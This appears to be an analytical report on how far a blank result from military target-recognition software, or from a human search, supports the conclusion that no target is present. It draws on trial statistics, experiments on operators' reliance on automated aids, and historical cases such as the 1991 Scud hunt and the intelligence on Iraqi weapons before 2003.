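In 2005 an Air Force study panel described a programme that had changed its sensor between development and production. The library of target images, which had been expensive to collect with the first sensor, worked less well with the second.

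### The 2005 study panel and the pressure to accept misses

The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board panel concluded in *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005) that no single sensor was then robust enough to detect all classes of target through camouflage and clutter. The panel based this expert judgement on nine days of briefings rather than on an experiment, and the detectors have changed completely since. The physical part of the argument is less dated, because a roof still blocks a camera's view whatever software processes the picture.

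Dougherty also reports independent tests of radar software from several developers, on images that the developers had not seen. The images had a resolution of 0.3 m and showed 12 types of target and 15 types of other vehicle against several backgrounds, with some targets obscured. The results are among the few public ones that give a detection rate together with a false alarm rate.

| Setting | Probability of detection | False alarms from clutter per square kilometre |
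|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.9 | about 1 |
| Strict | 0.5 | about 0.02 |

If the ground is divided into 100 m squares, one false alarm per square kilometre is a rate of 1% per square. By Bayes' rule, a blank result then lowers a 50% prior probability that a square contains a target to 9% at the sensitive setting and 33% at the strict one. The same software on the same image can therefore give strong or weak evidence of absence, depending on a setting that the reader of a report may never learn.

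There is a practical reason to choose the strict setting. The panel worked out how fast one aircraft can search if it has to stop and check every false alarm:

effective search rate = α / (1 + αφT)

Here α is the area the aircraft covers per hour without stopping, φ is the number of false alarms per square kilometre and T is the time each check takes, in hours. The denominator grows with the number of checks. In the panel's example, α is 4,000 square kilometres per hour. If each check takes one minute, the false alarm rates in the table give an effective rate of 59 square kilometres per hour at the sensitive setting and about 1,700 at the strict one.

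The strict setting misses half of the targets but would find about sixteen times as many per hour as the sensitive setting, provided that targets are rare and evenly spread. It therefore suits a commander who wants to find as many targets as possible, and it would score better on counts of targets per day, like those for Maven. The sensitive setting is slower but is better for checking whether one valley is empty.

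For the near term, the panel recommended running radar software at reduced detection rates, limiting the types of target and keeping a person involved. It expected concealment and deception to make performance even worse, but gave no figures.

### The Army's 2026 tests and the striped trucks

The US Army is now testing aided target recognition for drones. Its C5ISR Center, a research and development organisation, has tried the software with an operational unit and adapted it in response to the soldiers' comments. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported in 2026 that the Army was planning a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Army trains the software on images from a range of environments to help it find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. The article contains no detection rate, false alarm rate or number of hidden targets, so it gives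 no reason to trust this software more than any other when it finds no targets.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine is just as incomplete. In 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted with bold black and white stripes, and later of one with a swirling pattern. Experts told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint was meant to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said that patterns missing from a detector's training images would "certainly have an effect" on it. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, saying that the trucks no longer resemble what the software has learned to recognize.

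Humphreys also gave the main reason to expect a short-lived effect, which is that developers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, although the Russians can then change the pattern. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for military technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was adapting continuously, but it declined to give details and has an interest in appearing to keep up. According to an article from *The Economist*, published in Spanish by Infobae, people still fly most combat drones remotely, and the stripes would hardly fool these pilots.

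Thermal cameras may also weaken the effect, since a warm engine should show up whatever paint surrounds it. But black stripes warm up more than white ones in sunshine, so some of the pattern could still appear in a thermal image. Neither article has evidence on this.

Both also lack a measurement of the stripes' effect on visible-light detectors. A fair test would count how many painted and unpainted trucks the software reported on the same roads, under the same drones. Comparing losses would not be enough, because crews on the most dangerous roads may be the first to paint their trucks, which could make the paint look useless even if it worked. And where a person flies the drone, a truck's survival is weak evidence about the software. Until someone publishes such a test, an operator can treat "present, but painted in an unfamiliar way" as one more hidden state in the calculation, with an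 unknown detection rate.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, similarly said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising Russian aircraft with tyres laid on their wings. She had access to these systems, so she was better placed to know than an outside expert, but she too gave no failure rate.

### What a trial must report to support "absent"

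To support a claim that a place is empty, a trial report needs at least the following:

- the operating conditions, including the types of target and cover, the sensor, the distance, the viewing angle, the weather and the background
- the number of different targets, with the concealed ones counted separately for each kind of cover
- the threshold, the version of the software and any filter that removes detections afterwards
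- every miss, including targets that the scoring rules would normally excuse
- the number of empty places searched and the false alarms in them

Separate counts for exposed and concealed targets matter because a high detection rate for easy targets can hide a low rate for difficult ones. If a trial uses 270 vehicles in the open and 30 under nets, and the software misses 15, all under nets, its overall detection rate is 95%, but its rate for netted vehicles is 50%. Assuming a 5% false alarm rate and a 50% probability that a vehicle is present before the search, a negative result lowers that probability to 5% using the overall detection rate, but only to 34% using the rate for netted vehicles.

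Even a perfect score can leave a lot of doubt if the trial was small. If the true miss rate is m and the targets are independent, the chance of finding all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a score only 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 hidden targets, m is 9.5%, and the quick approximation 3/n gives 10%. The last column below shows what a blank result would mean if the miss rate were at the limit m, with a 50% prior and a 5% false alarm rate.

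| Hidden targets in the trial | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate | Probability of a target after a blank result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% | 21% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 9% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% | 14% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1% |

The true miss rate may be much lower than the limit. But if a commander needs the probability that a target is present to be below 1%, a trial with 30 hidden vehicles cannot show that it is, even if the software misses none. Starting from an even prior, that would take a very large trial, with about 310 hidden vehicles and no misses.

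Testers can easily overstate n, the number of independent tests. If they hide six trucks and film each from five similar positions, they get 30 results. But if a net that fails to hide a truck from one position also fails from the other four, the trial is worth little more than six independent tests. If the detector misses nothing, the highest plausible miss rate is then about 39%, not the 9.5% that 30 independent tests would give.

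Testing on more targets doesn't make up for testing on the wrong kind. A test on three hundred trucks under summer foliage in Arizona would set a limit only for trucks under similar cover in similar light. The 2021 Air Force test suggests that this limit might mean little if the sensor or the angle changes.

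## Experiments on people using aids that miss targets

In most systems, a person also looks at some of the imagery and may find targets that the software missed. The number they find depends partly on whether they search the places where the software reported nothing.

Psychologists who study automation distinguish compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (taking the absence of an alert as a sign that no further search is needed). An operator can comply with every alert and still search the unmarked ground carefully, or distrust the alerts but search nowhere else. Only reliance applies to a negative result, because there is no alert to comply with.

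The cost of reliance can be calculated. Let d be the aid's probability of detection, h the share of the aid's misses that a person would find by searching, and r the share of unmarked places that the person leaves unsearched. If the person never dismisses a correct alert, then

overall probability of detection = d + (1 − d)(1 − r)h

Suppose that h, the share of the aid's missed targets that a person finds by searching every unmarked place, is 50%. With an aid that detects 80% of targets, a person who searches these places raises the overall detection rate to 90%, while one who searches none leaves it at 80%. With an aid that detects 20%, the rates are 60% and 20%. Not searching unmarked places therefore lowers the detection rate by 40 percentage points with the poorer aid, compared with 10 with the better one.

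Relying on the aid may be the best choice if it is better than the person and there is no time to search everything. But an aid and a person with the same average performance can miss different targets. In this invented example, half of the targets are hidden, and the person's errors are independent of the aid's.

| Who searches | Detected in the open | Detected when hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
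| The aid, with a person who relies on it completely | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| The person without an aid | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| The aid, then the person wherever it reported nothing | 97% | 52% | 74.5% |

A person who starts to rely on this aid finds as many targets overall as before but only half as many of the hidden ones. Someone who looked only at the average would not notice the change.

### The Fort Sill experiments

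One series of experiments, described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), tested students on photographs of Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. About half of the slides showed one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees, and the rest showed only terrain. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second. Participants then saw the answer of a "contrast detector", which they believed was a program that scanned the photograph for signs of a person. It displayed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Participants then gave their own answer, taking as long as they liked, and rated their confidence in it.

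According to *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 college students viewed 226 slides, either without an aid or with one that was correct about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The aided students' error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers call the first kind of error misuse (relying on the aid too much) and the second disuse (relying on it too little). Misuse was more common than disuse at all three accuracy levels.

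The figures don't fully support the labels "misuse" and "disuse". If a student ignored the aid, and the aid's errors had nothing to do with how hard a slide was, the student would be wrong equally often whether the aid was right or wrong. Giving the aid's answer any weight makes the student wrong more often when the aid is wrong and less often when it is right. Suppose that a student is right 80% of the time alone, cannot tell which answers are doubtful, and has an aid that is right 90% of the time. The student's best strategy is to copy every answer, which halves the errors. By the researchers' measure, this student would have a misuse rate of 100% and a disuse rate of zero.

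Some of the students may have relied on the aid too little. If the two error rates held for those with the 90% aid, their overall error rate was roughly 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.27, or 14%, while copying the aid would have given 10%. With the 60% aid, the same calculation gives 19%, far below the 40% from copying. The comparison is rough because the published rates are averages over the three groups and come from the area under a ROC curve instead of a count of wrong answers.

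The aid's accuracy seemed to make no difference to the bias. This is the better evidence of a problem, because people should rely much more on an aid that is right 90% of the time than on one that is right 60% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that the students learned the aid's accuracy only early in the task, and suggest that feedback after every slide might have changed the result.

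The figure of 0.27 also combines two errors. Students who accepted a wrong "absent" missed a soldier (a failure of reliance), while those who accepted a wrong "present" raised a false alarm (a failure of compliance). Because the published rate does not separate these errors, it cannot be used as the probability that a person will overlook a target after a wrong "absent".

Another version of the experiment used an aid whose "absent" answers were always correct and whose "present" answers were correct 67% of the time. If half of the slides contained a soldier, this aid would display "absent" for 25 slides in every 100. A student could accept those 25 answers and judge the other 75 slides unaided, which should never be worse than working alone. Yet people without the aid did better than those with it. Negative results that are always correct are therefore not enough to improve a person's decisions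 if the aid also raises many false alarms.

### Seeing the aid's answer before or after deciding

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the first result to automation bias, a term Mosier and Skitka introduced in 1996 for using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. A person who sees "absent" before making up their mind may stop thinking about the slide.

In a second set of experiments, the students viewed each slide, answered, and rated their confidence before learning the contrast detector's answer. After 200 slides, some were told how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who knew that the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own. In a related experiment, 67% did so after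 learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one experiment explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

The reversal from misuse to disuse suggests that the order matters, but the two sets of experiments also involved different decisions. In the first, students could use the aid on every slide. In the second, they placed a single bet on 200 slides they had already completed. Some may have wanted credit for their own work, and this cost little, since a student with a 20% error rate who turned down an aid with a 10% error rate gave up about 50 cents on average.

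An analyst who searches an image before seeing the software's output provides a separate look at it. One who glances at the image after seeing a blank result may provide much less, even if both analysts report "nothing found". Multiplying the analyst's miss rate by the software's assumes that the two searched independently, which is easier to justify when the analyst searches first.

### An aid that caught two targets in ten

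In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) tested an aid that missed most targets. In the experiment, 24 students acted as the gunner in a simulated Army vehicle. During each 15-minute drive, they looked for ten hostile soldiers and ten civilians along the route, used a ground robot to find targets elsewhere, and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds. The aid used a vibrating belt and a mark on the screen to signal the direction of hostile soldiers, but never of civilians.

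Half of the students had an aid that missed targets, and half had one that raised false alarms. There were 20 possible alert situations, ten with a hostile soldier and ten without.

| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Hostile soldier present when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss-prone | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 of 18 |
| False-alarm-prone | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 of 2 |

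Chen and Terrence describe both aids as 60% reliable, since each was correct in 12 of the 20 situations. But when an aid gave no alert, the probability of a hostile soldier fell from 50% to only 44% with the miss-prone aid, and to zero with the false-alarm-prone one. An operator therefore cannot judge from overall accuracy alone how much a negative result means.

The next table shows the average share of targets that the students found. The robot task was more demanding when they had to study still images from the robot's sensors, and most demanding when they had to drive the robot.

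| Target and aid | Watching the robot's video | Checking the robot's images | Driving the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, miss-prone aid | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Hostile, false-alarm-prone aid | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Civilian, miss-prone aid | 58% | 47% | 41% |
| Civilian, false-alarm-prone aid | 33% | 44% | 32% |

With the miss-prone aid, the students found far more hostile soldiers than the two it signalled, so they did not rely on it completely. Even if they found both of those, they found at least 51%, 42% and 38% of the other eight in the three conditions. These figures are not far below the shares of civilians they found, which they never had help finding. The lack of a signal does not seem to have stopped most of them from looking.

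The false-alarm-prone aid alerted the students to every hostile soldier, but they still failed to find between 22% and 45% of them. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence with a perfectly reliable aid, the detection rate was over 80%. False alarms can therefore lead to misses by making people less willing to act on correct alerts, so people may still miss many targets when using software that misses few.

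People differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Chen and Terrence used a questionnaire to measure attentional control, which is how well people think they can concentrate and switch between tasks. This table gives the share of hostile soldiers found by students with low and high scores.

| Aid | Attentional control | Watching video | Checking images | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss-prone | Low (7 students) | 60% | 49% | 40% |
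| Miss-prone | High (5 students) | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| False-alarm-prone | Low (5 students) | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| False-alarm-prone | High (7 students) | 74% | 47% | 59% |

Students with low scores did better with the false-alarm-prone aid, apparently because they followed its alerts. With the miss-prone aid, they found fewer targets as the robot task became harder, which Chen and Terrence interpret as growing reliance on the aid. While driving, they may have found only about a quarter of the soldiers that the aid had missed, compared with more than half for students with high scores. If this interpretation is right, people rely on a silent aid most when they are busiest and least likely to notice its misses.

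The evidence for this is thin. For hostile soldiers, the overall interaction between type of aid and attentional control was statistically significant, but the growth in reliance under heavier work was not, and it comes from groups of seven and five students. Chen and Terrence also report a significant interaction for civilians, which they use to estimate how much attention the students gave to the gunner's view. However, the test statistic they print (F = 3.60, with 1 and 16 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, above their 5% limit. Nobody in the experiment worked without an aid, so it cannot show whether either aid was better than none.

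### Do misses affect only reliance?

According to one theory, compliance and reliance are largely separate. False alarms reduce compliance because people learn to ignore alerts. Misses reduce reliance because people learn to keep checking when there is no alert, which takes attention away from their other work. Chen and Terrence cite experiments by Dixon and Wickens (2006) that support the theory. In a later experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), misses again affected only reliance, but false alarms reduced both. The researchers suggested that false alarms lower people's trust in the whole system.

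The disagreement matters for setting the software's threshold, because lowering it reduces misses but adds false alarms. If the two responses are separate, the extra false alarms should make operators slower to act on alerts without changing how they treat blank areas. If false alarms also reduce reliance, operators may spend time searching areas that the software has become better at clearing. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Sorkin and Woods (1985), which found that the threshold at which an aid performs best alone is not necessarily the one at which the person and the aid perform best together.

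Chen and Terrence hoped that differences between people would explain the conflicting findings, but their data do not resolve the conflict. They cite the results of students with high attentional control as evidence that compliance and reliance are separate, then say the same students' results agree with the 2007 finding that false alarms do more harm overall. The results for the robot task are also mixed. Students driving the robot found 77% of its targets with the false-alarm-prone aid and 64% with the miss-prone one, as the theory of separate effects predicts. When they checked still images, they found fewer with the false-alarm-prone aid (64%) than with the miss-prone one (74%).

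A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that false alarms can do more harm than misses. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 140 students and online workers click on every tank in a series of computer-generated grassland scenes. The aids marked tanks by placing icons above them. One group used aids that left some tanks unmarked, and the other used aids that marked some houses as tanks. The aids' reliability ranged from 25% to 100%, and each participant also searched some scenes with no aid.

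The miss-prone aids never made performance worse than having no aid, even when they marked only a quarter of the tanks. Participants searched longer and reported more fatigue as these aids missed more tanks. As false alarms increased with the other aids, participants searched for less time, clicked on more houses and missed more real tanks. Even a fairly small number of false alarms made them miss more tanks than they did with no aid. The harm was greater for distant tanks.

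One result contradicts the usual account of false alarms, which predicts that people who get too many will ignore the aid's marks. These participants instead accepted more of the wrong ones. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the number of icons overwhelmed them and that they gave up searching carefully.

The result does not show that an aid's misses are harmless in military imagery. No tree or building blocked the view of any tank, so participants could often see what the aid had missed. Each unmarked tank they found also reminded them that the aid was unreliable, and the training had already shown them an aid at its worst. An analyst whose software misses vehicles under nets gets few such reminders, because the analyst misses most of them too. Monfort and colleagues warn that the difference between misses and false alarms might reverse in a harder search.

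### "Unknown" replies and stated reliability

Combat identification aids, which help soldiers avoid firing on their own side, raise a similar problem. The soldier's device sends a signal to a person or vehicle, and friendly ones carry a transponder that replies. If the device gets no reply, it displays "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

An "unknown" reading means that the device detected no friendly signal, so Bayes' rule applies to it as it does to other negative results. Suppose that 90% of friendly soldiers have a working transponder and that nobody else sends a reply. If half of the people a soldier meets are friendly, about 9% of those marked "unknown" are friends. If 80% are friendly, the figure rises to 29% even though the device works equally well, so a soldier who reads "unknown" as "enemy" would be wrong far more often.

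Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether telling people an aid's reliability helps. In a simulated identification task, 24 participants used an aid whose reliability varied, and half knew how reliable it was at each stage. Those who knew adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of displaying the reliability and found that the format also affected how well people adjusted.

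This seems to conflict with the Fort Sill experiments, in which the aid's accuracy made no difference to the bias. Timing may explain the difference, since the Fort Sill students learned the accuracy early and had to remember it through about 200 slides. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite work from 1995 in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness made people less likely to ignore the alarm.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), gives less reason for optimism. The analysis covered 29 active-duty soldiers. In virtual reality, a figure in uniform walked towards each soldier, who had to decide from its camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. A box always surrounded the figure. In some trials, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed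 the aid's current estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy.

The estimates had little effect on the overall error rate, but they seemed to change decisions about figures that started far away and wore an unmixed pattern. With the box alone, an estimated 18% of "enemy" answers about these figures were wrong, compared with 38% of "friendly" answers, so the soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy. That caution disappeared when the error rate for "enemy" answers rose to 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. Gardony and colleagues take this as a sign that the soldiers trusted the aid more when they could not see well themselves.

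If they are right, people rely on an aid most where they are least able to check it, which in aerial images would include vehicles in shade or under trees. The evidence is indirect, and the estimates have wide margins of error. The box also appeared around the figure in every trial, so the experiment never tested what soldiers do when the aid misses a target.

Telling people how reliable an aid is can help them decide how much weight to give its answer, but a figure measured in easier conditions can make them rely on the aid more confidently and be wrong more often.

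### When targets are rare

In most of these experiments, targets were common. Half of the Fort Sill slides contained a soldier, Chen and Terrence's students passed a hostile soldier every 90 seconds on average, and eight of every nine scenes in Monfort and colleagues' miss-prone condition contained a tank. But an analyst searching satellite images may look at hundreds of empty squares for each one that contains a vehicle.

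How often targets appear probably matters a great deal. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching pictures for an object miss a larger share of the objects when few of the pictures contain one. After a hundred pictures without the object, a person tends to spend less time on the next. Radiologists face a similar problem with software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The marks can draw their attention away from the rest of the image or lead them to stop searching too soon, especially when disease is rare.

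A good detector makes this worse because it finds most of the targets, leaving few in the ground that the person still has to search. In the invented example at the start of the report, one square in ten held a vehicle, but only about one in 44 of the squares that the software left blank did. Checking those squares is therefore much duller than searching all of the ground without help, and the remaining vehicles are likely to be harder to find.

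Suppose the person would find half of the vehicles the software misses if misses were common, but only a quarter when they are this rare. If the software detects 80% of vehicles, the person and software together would miss 15% of vehicles instead of 10%, even though neither the software nor the person's eyesight had changed.

The rarity of tanks may also account for part of the harm that Monfort and colleagues attribute to false alarms. Each set of nine scenes had 36 objects that counted as targets, but for the group whose aid gave false alarms, these included the wrongly marked houses. That group therefore had fewer real tanks to find as the aid became less reliable. At 25% reliability it had 9, while the other group still had 36. Some of the extra misses could have come from this difference rather than from the false alarms. An experiment that kept the number of tanks equal could separate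 the two explanations.

### Students, short tasks and trained analysts

Most participants in these experiments were students with little at stake. Chen and Terrence's students had about two and a half hours of training and an hour of testing, and Monfort and colleagues' participants typically finished in under 40 minutes. Trained analysts differ from these participants in ways that could make them better or worse at catching an aid's misses.

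Analysts may be much better than the Fort Sill students at seeing through camouflage. Jagwire's *'Camouflage breakers' can find a target in less than a second* describes research at Augusta University in which trained people could identify a camouflaged target after one-twentieth of a second, a fifteenth of the time the students had. An analyst with this skill might have less reason to rely on the software and would find more of the targets it missed, but only by looking at the right part of the image.

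Short experiments cannot easily reproduce the conditions analysts work under. Analysts search for much longer than students in an experiment and see far fewer targets. Monfort and colleagues expect even highly motivated soldiers to lose concentration eventually during a long search. Analysts may also have used their software for months without learning of a single miss, whereas students often see an aid fail within minutes.

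The closest test of experienced operators dealt with false alarms. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 Army drone operators, who averaged about six years' experience, an hour-long simulated mission with a target identification aid. The aid's alerts were 90% correct for half the operators and 70% correct for the other half. Earlier studies, many of them non-military, had led the researchers to expect a large difference in trust, about one standard deviation. The two main trust questionnaires showed no significant difference, and the measured effect was less than 0.2 standard deviations.

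The experiment was too small to show that professionals are less sensitive to an aid's accuracy than students are. With 11 operators in each group, an effect of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 1.0, which barely excludes even the large effect that the researchers expected. They had wanted 34 operators, but the pandemic prevented them from recruiting that many. On one question, operators with the better aid were more likely to say that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain. The difference in trust was largest among the most tired operators, who had come to the laboratory after a working day of more than 12 hours. These findings are only hints because the groups were small, and they provide little evidence about how operators respond when an aid reports no target, because this aid's errors were false alarms.

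Reported trust in an aid is a poor substitute for observing how people use it. Monfort and colleagues' two groups reported similar trust, although one missed more than four times as many targets as the other. Chen and Terrence found no significant difference in trust between students with high and low attentional control, although the two groups used the aids very differently. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, still describe how closely reported trust matches actual use of automation as unclear. An analyst who says "I always check the blank areas" may be checking them much less carefully than they believe.

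*Leading the Convoy* studied how people choose between conflicting advice from a person and from software. It compared 126 undergraduates, with an average age of 19, with 29 members of special operations forces, with an average age of 38. A difference between the groups could therefore come from age as easily as from military experience or training.

The experiments show that an aid's answer can lead people to repeat its errors, that false alarms can cause people to miss targets, and that the effect differs between individuals. None of them measures h in the formula at the start of this section, the share of the software's misses that a trained analyst would catch in real imagery. To measure it, testers would have to give working analysts long sets of mostly empty images, include a few targets that the software had missed, and record which of those the analysts found. Until someone does this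 for a given system and kind of concealment, a commander has no measurements to justify raising the software's probability of detection to account for the analyst's check.

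## Military searches in which nothing was found or seen

Official inquiries and histories describe three military searches in which people misjudged what was there, partly because of what they had not found or seen. In 1991, aircrews hunted for mobile missile launchers in Iraq. In 2002 and early 2003, intelligence agencies looked for signs of Iraqi chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In August 2021, an American team watched drone video of a compound in Kabul before firing a missile at a car there.

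In all three cases, people did most of the looking, with the help of radar, thermal cameras, satellites or drone video. None of the cases tested modern detection software, so they provide no miss rates for current detectors. Bayes' rule still works the same way whether a person or a program reports that nothing is there.

### The hunt for Iraq's mobile missile launchers

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The missiles were too inaccurate to be of much military use, but the American-led coalition feared that Israel would retaliate and that the coalition's Arab members would then leave. Iraq fired all of them from mobile launchers, large trucks that crews hid in places such as culverts and highway underpasses, brought out mostly at night, and drove away within minutes of firing.

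In late 1990, before the Gulf War, crews of three types of strike aircraft searched at night for a real Scud launcher in a project called Touted Gleem. They had its precise coordinates, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a history that the US Air Force commissioned, reports that it was still "virtually impossible to find", especially when its missile was not raised for firing. The crews apparently missed it almost every time.

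Before the war, analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) also saw vehicles disappear from known bases, a sign that the launchers had left, but could not find out where they had gone. They mostly reported the disappearances as small, isolated changes. Planners in Riyadh did not recognise a widespread dispersal and still hoped that heavy attacks on the fixed launch sites would largely remove the threat. Iraq never used those sites, and it fired its first missiles at Israel the night after the attacks began.

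The coalition rarely found launchers before they fired, so its aircraft patrolled near the launch areas. When a crew saw a launch, they tried to find the launcher before it left.

| Result of the hunt | Number |
|---|---|
| Missiles that Iraq launched | 88 |
| Launches that patrolling aircrews saw | 42 |
| Times that these crews located a target well enough to attack it | 8 |
| Launchers that aircrews claimed to have destroyed | about 80 |
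| Claims that investigators could confirm | 0 |
| Launchers known to have survived the war | 19 |

Rosenau (2001) gives the figure of eight in *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*. He writes that the crews saw launchers on the 42 occasions, but according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey they saw launches. The Survey's account is more plausible, because a launch at night was visible for many miles.

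Crews that saw a launch therefore found something to attack 19% of the time. If 19% were the probability of detection and the false alarm rate were 5%, finding nothing would lower the probability that a launcher was present only from 50% to 46%. The true detection rate could be higher, because some launchers had probably left before the aircraft arrived, or lower, because some of the eight targets may have been trucks or decoys. A patrol with no launch to guide it would probably have done worse.

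The Survey attributes the failure to find launchers mainly to the sensors. A launcher's radar and infrared signatures were easy to mask and hard to distinguish from those of trucks and other background objects. Crews generally could not find a launcher even when told that a missile had just left a particular area of one square mile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought that an experienced crew in an F-15E strike aircraft had a "pretty good chance" of finding a launcher if it knew the launcher's position to within a kilometre or two. The Israelis argued during the war that the patrols were not aggressive enough, since the aircraft typically stayed above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas instead of over them. The pre-war trial, however, supports the historians' explanation, because crews failed to find a launcher even when they had its coordinates.

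Accounts of the Gulf War Scud hunt differ because they count different flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. The Gulf War Air Power Survey counts about 1,460 strikes. Only about 215 of these were reported attacks on mobile launchers, while nearly half hit fixed sites or possible hiding places and about 30% hit factories and other infrastructure. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from roughly 1,000 patrols that found no launcher and bombed something else.

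Many of the thousand patrols that found nothing used similar sensors to look for launchers hidden in similar ways, so their misses were no more independent than those of repeated passes over a vehicle under a net. Together, they are weaker evidence that few launchers were left than a thousand independent misses would be.

Crews also mistook other objects for launchers. According to the Survey, most of the claimed kills came from attacks that destroyed something, but usually a decoy, a tanker truck or another object with a similar signature. UN observers who later oversaw the destruction of the decoys could not tell the best ones from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards on the ground. Rosenau cites an estimate that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers when the war began. If that is right and 19 survived, the coalition destroyed at most 17, so at least 63 of the 80 claims were wrong or duplicates.

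According to a squadron history released by the US Department of Defense (1996), crews sometimes bombed coordinates without seeing a launcher. In one example from the history, on 2 February 1991, two pilots could not see their target because of darkness and bad weather, so they bombed a radar echo. One of them said that they saw something explode, but they never saw a launcher destroyed.

False claims like these could make later negative results more misleading. When commanders believed a claim, they lowered their estimate of how many launchers were left, so they would expect the next patrol to find fewer. When that patrol found nothing, the result seemed to confirm the claims.

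The Los Angeles Times' *New Strategy May Bring End to Scud Threat*, published during the war, reported that Iraq had fired 35 missiles in the first week, 18 in the second and only four so far in the third. Military officials gave much of the credit for the decline to a new system for finding launchers. The article also described a film that the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, showed at a briefing, in which bombs were said to destroy at least three mobile launchers. The Survey's historians think the vehicles were far more likely commercial fuel trucks.

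Launches later increased again, and Iraq fired about as many missiles in the last eight days of the war as in the second week. The historians accept that the hunt may have slowed the launches by harassing the crews. But crews in hiding do not fire either, so the lull could not show whether the launchers had been destroyed or were only hidden.

The coalition also searched on the ground. British special forces had been in western Iraq since 20 January, and American teams joined them on 7 February. According to Rosenau, the British teams relied mainly on eyesight. They could see a launch from thirty miles away across flat desert, and they used the layout of the roads to work out where the launcher would go next. But the region covered about 29,000 square miles, and fog, sandstorms and cold slowed the teams. When they found a target, aircraft took 50 minutes or more to attack it.

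Rosenau compares the launches at Israel, from the area where the ground teams worked, with those at Saudi Arabia, from an area where they did not. After the first week, the rates were about the same. He concludes that the ground search did not seriously reduce the threat, although it helped persuade Israel to stay out of the war. A different search method adds little if the searchers can cover only a small part of the area.

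The coalition did at least know that it was missing launchers, because missiles kept coming.

### Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion

The coalition also underestimated the size of Iraq's nuclear programme during the 1991 air campaign. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the target list on the eve of the war included one nuclear complex and a uranium mine. By the end of the war the list had grown to eight nuclear targets, and the DIA judged that bombing had destroyed five, damaged two and left one working. By October 1991, UN inspectors had uncovered 21 facilities involved in the programme, so at least 13 had not been on the list and were not covered by the DIA's assessment.

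When the Survey was written in the early 1990s, UN inspectors had not been able to confirm that Iraq had made biological weapons before the war. The Survey wrongly took this as one sign that the strikes on suspected biological weapons had been aimed at weapons that did not exist or had been moved. In 1995, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the war.

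Intelligence analysts had good reason to doubt that finding nothing in Iraq meant nothing was there. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned the next month after four years away and had found no stockpiles of such weapons by the time they left in March 2003. After the invasion, American-led search teams found none either.

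A presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. According to Time's *The intelligence community was dead wrong*, the commission added that "not one bit" of the pre-war intelligence could be confirmed afterwards.

The WMD Commission describes Iraq's ruthless security system and its sophisticated efforts to hide or disguise its activities, which intelligence agencies call "denial and deception". The United States had no embassy or official presence in the country. An analyst who found no sign of weapons could reasonably explain this by concealment. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggests that some of the errors may have come from going further and assuming that anything Iraq had not been proved to have destroyed still existed and was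 active.

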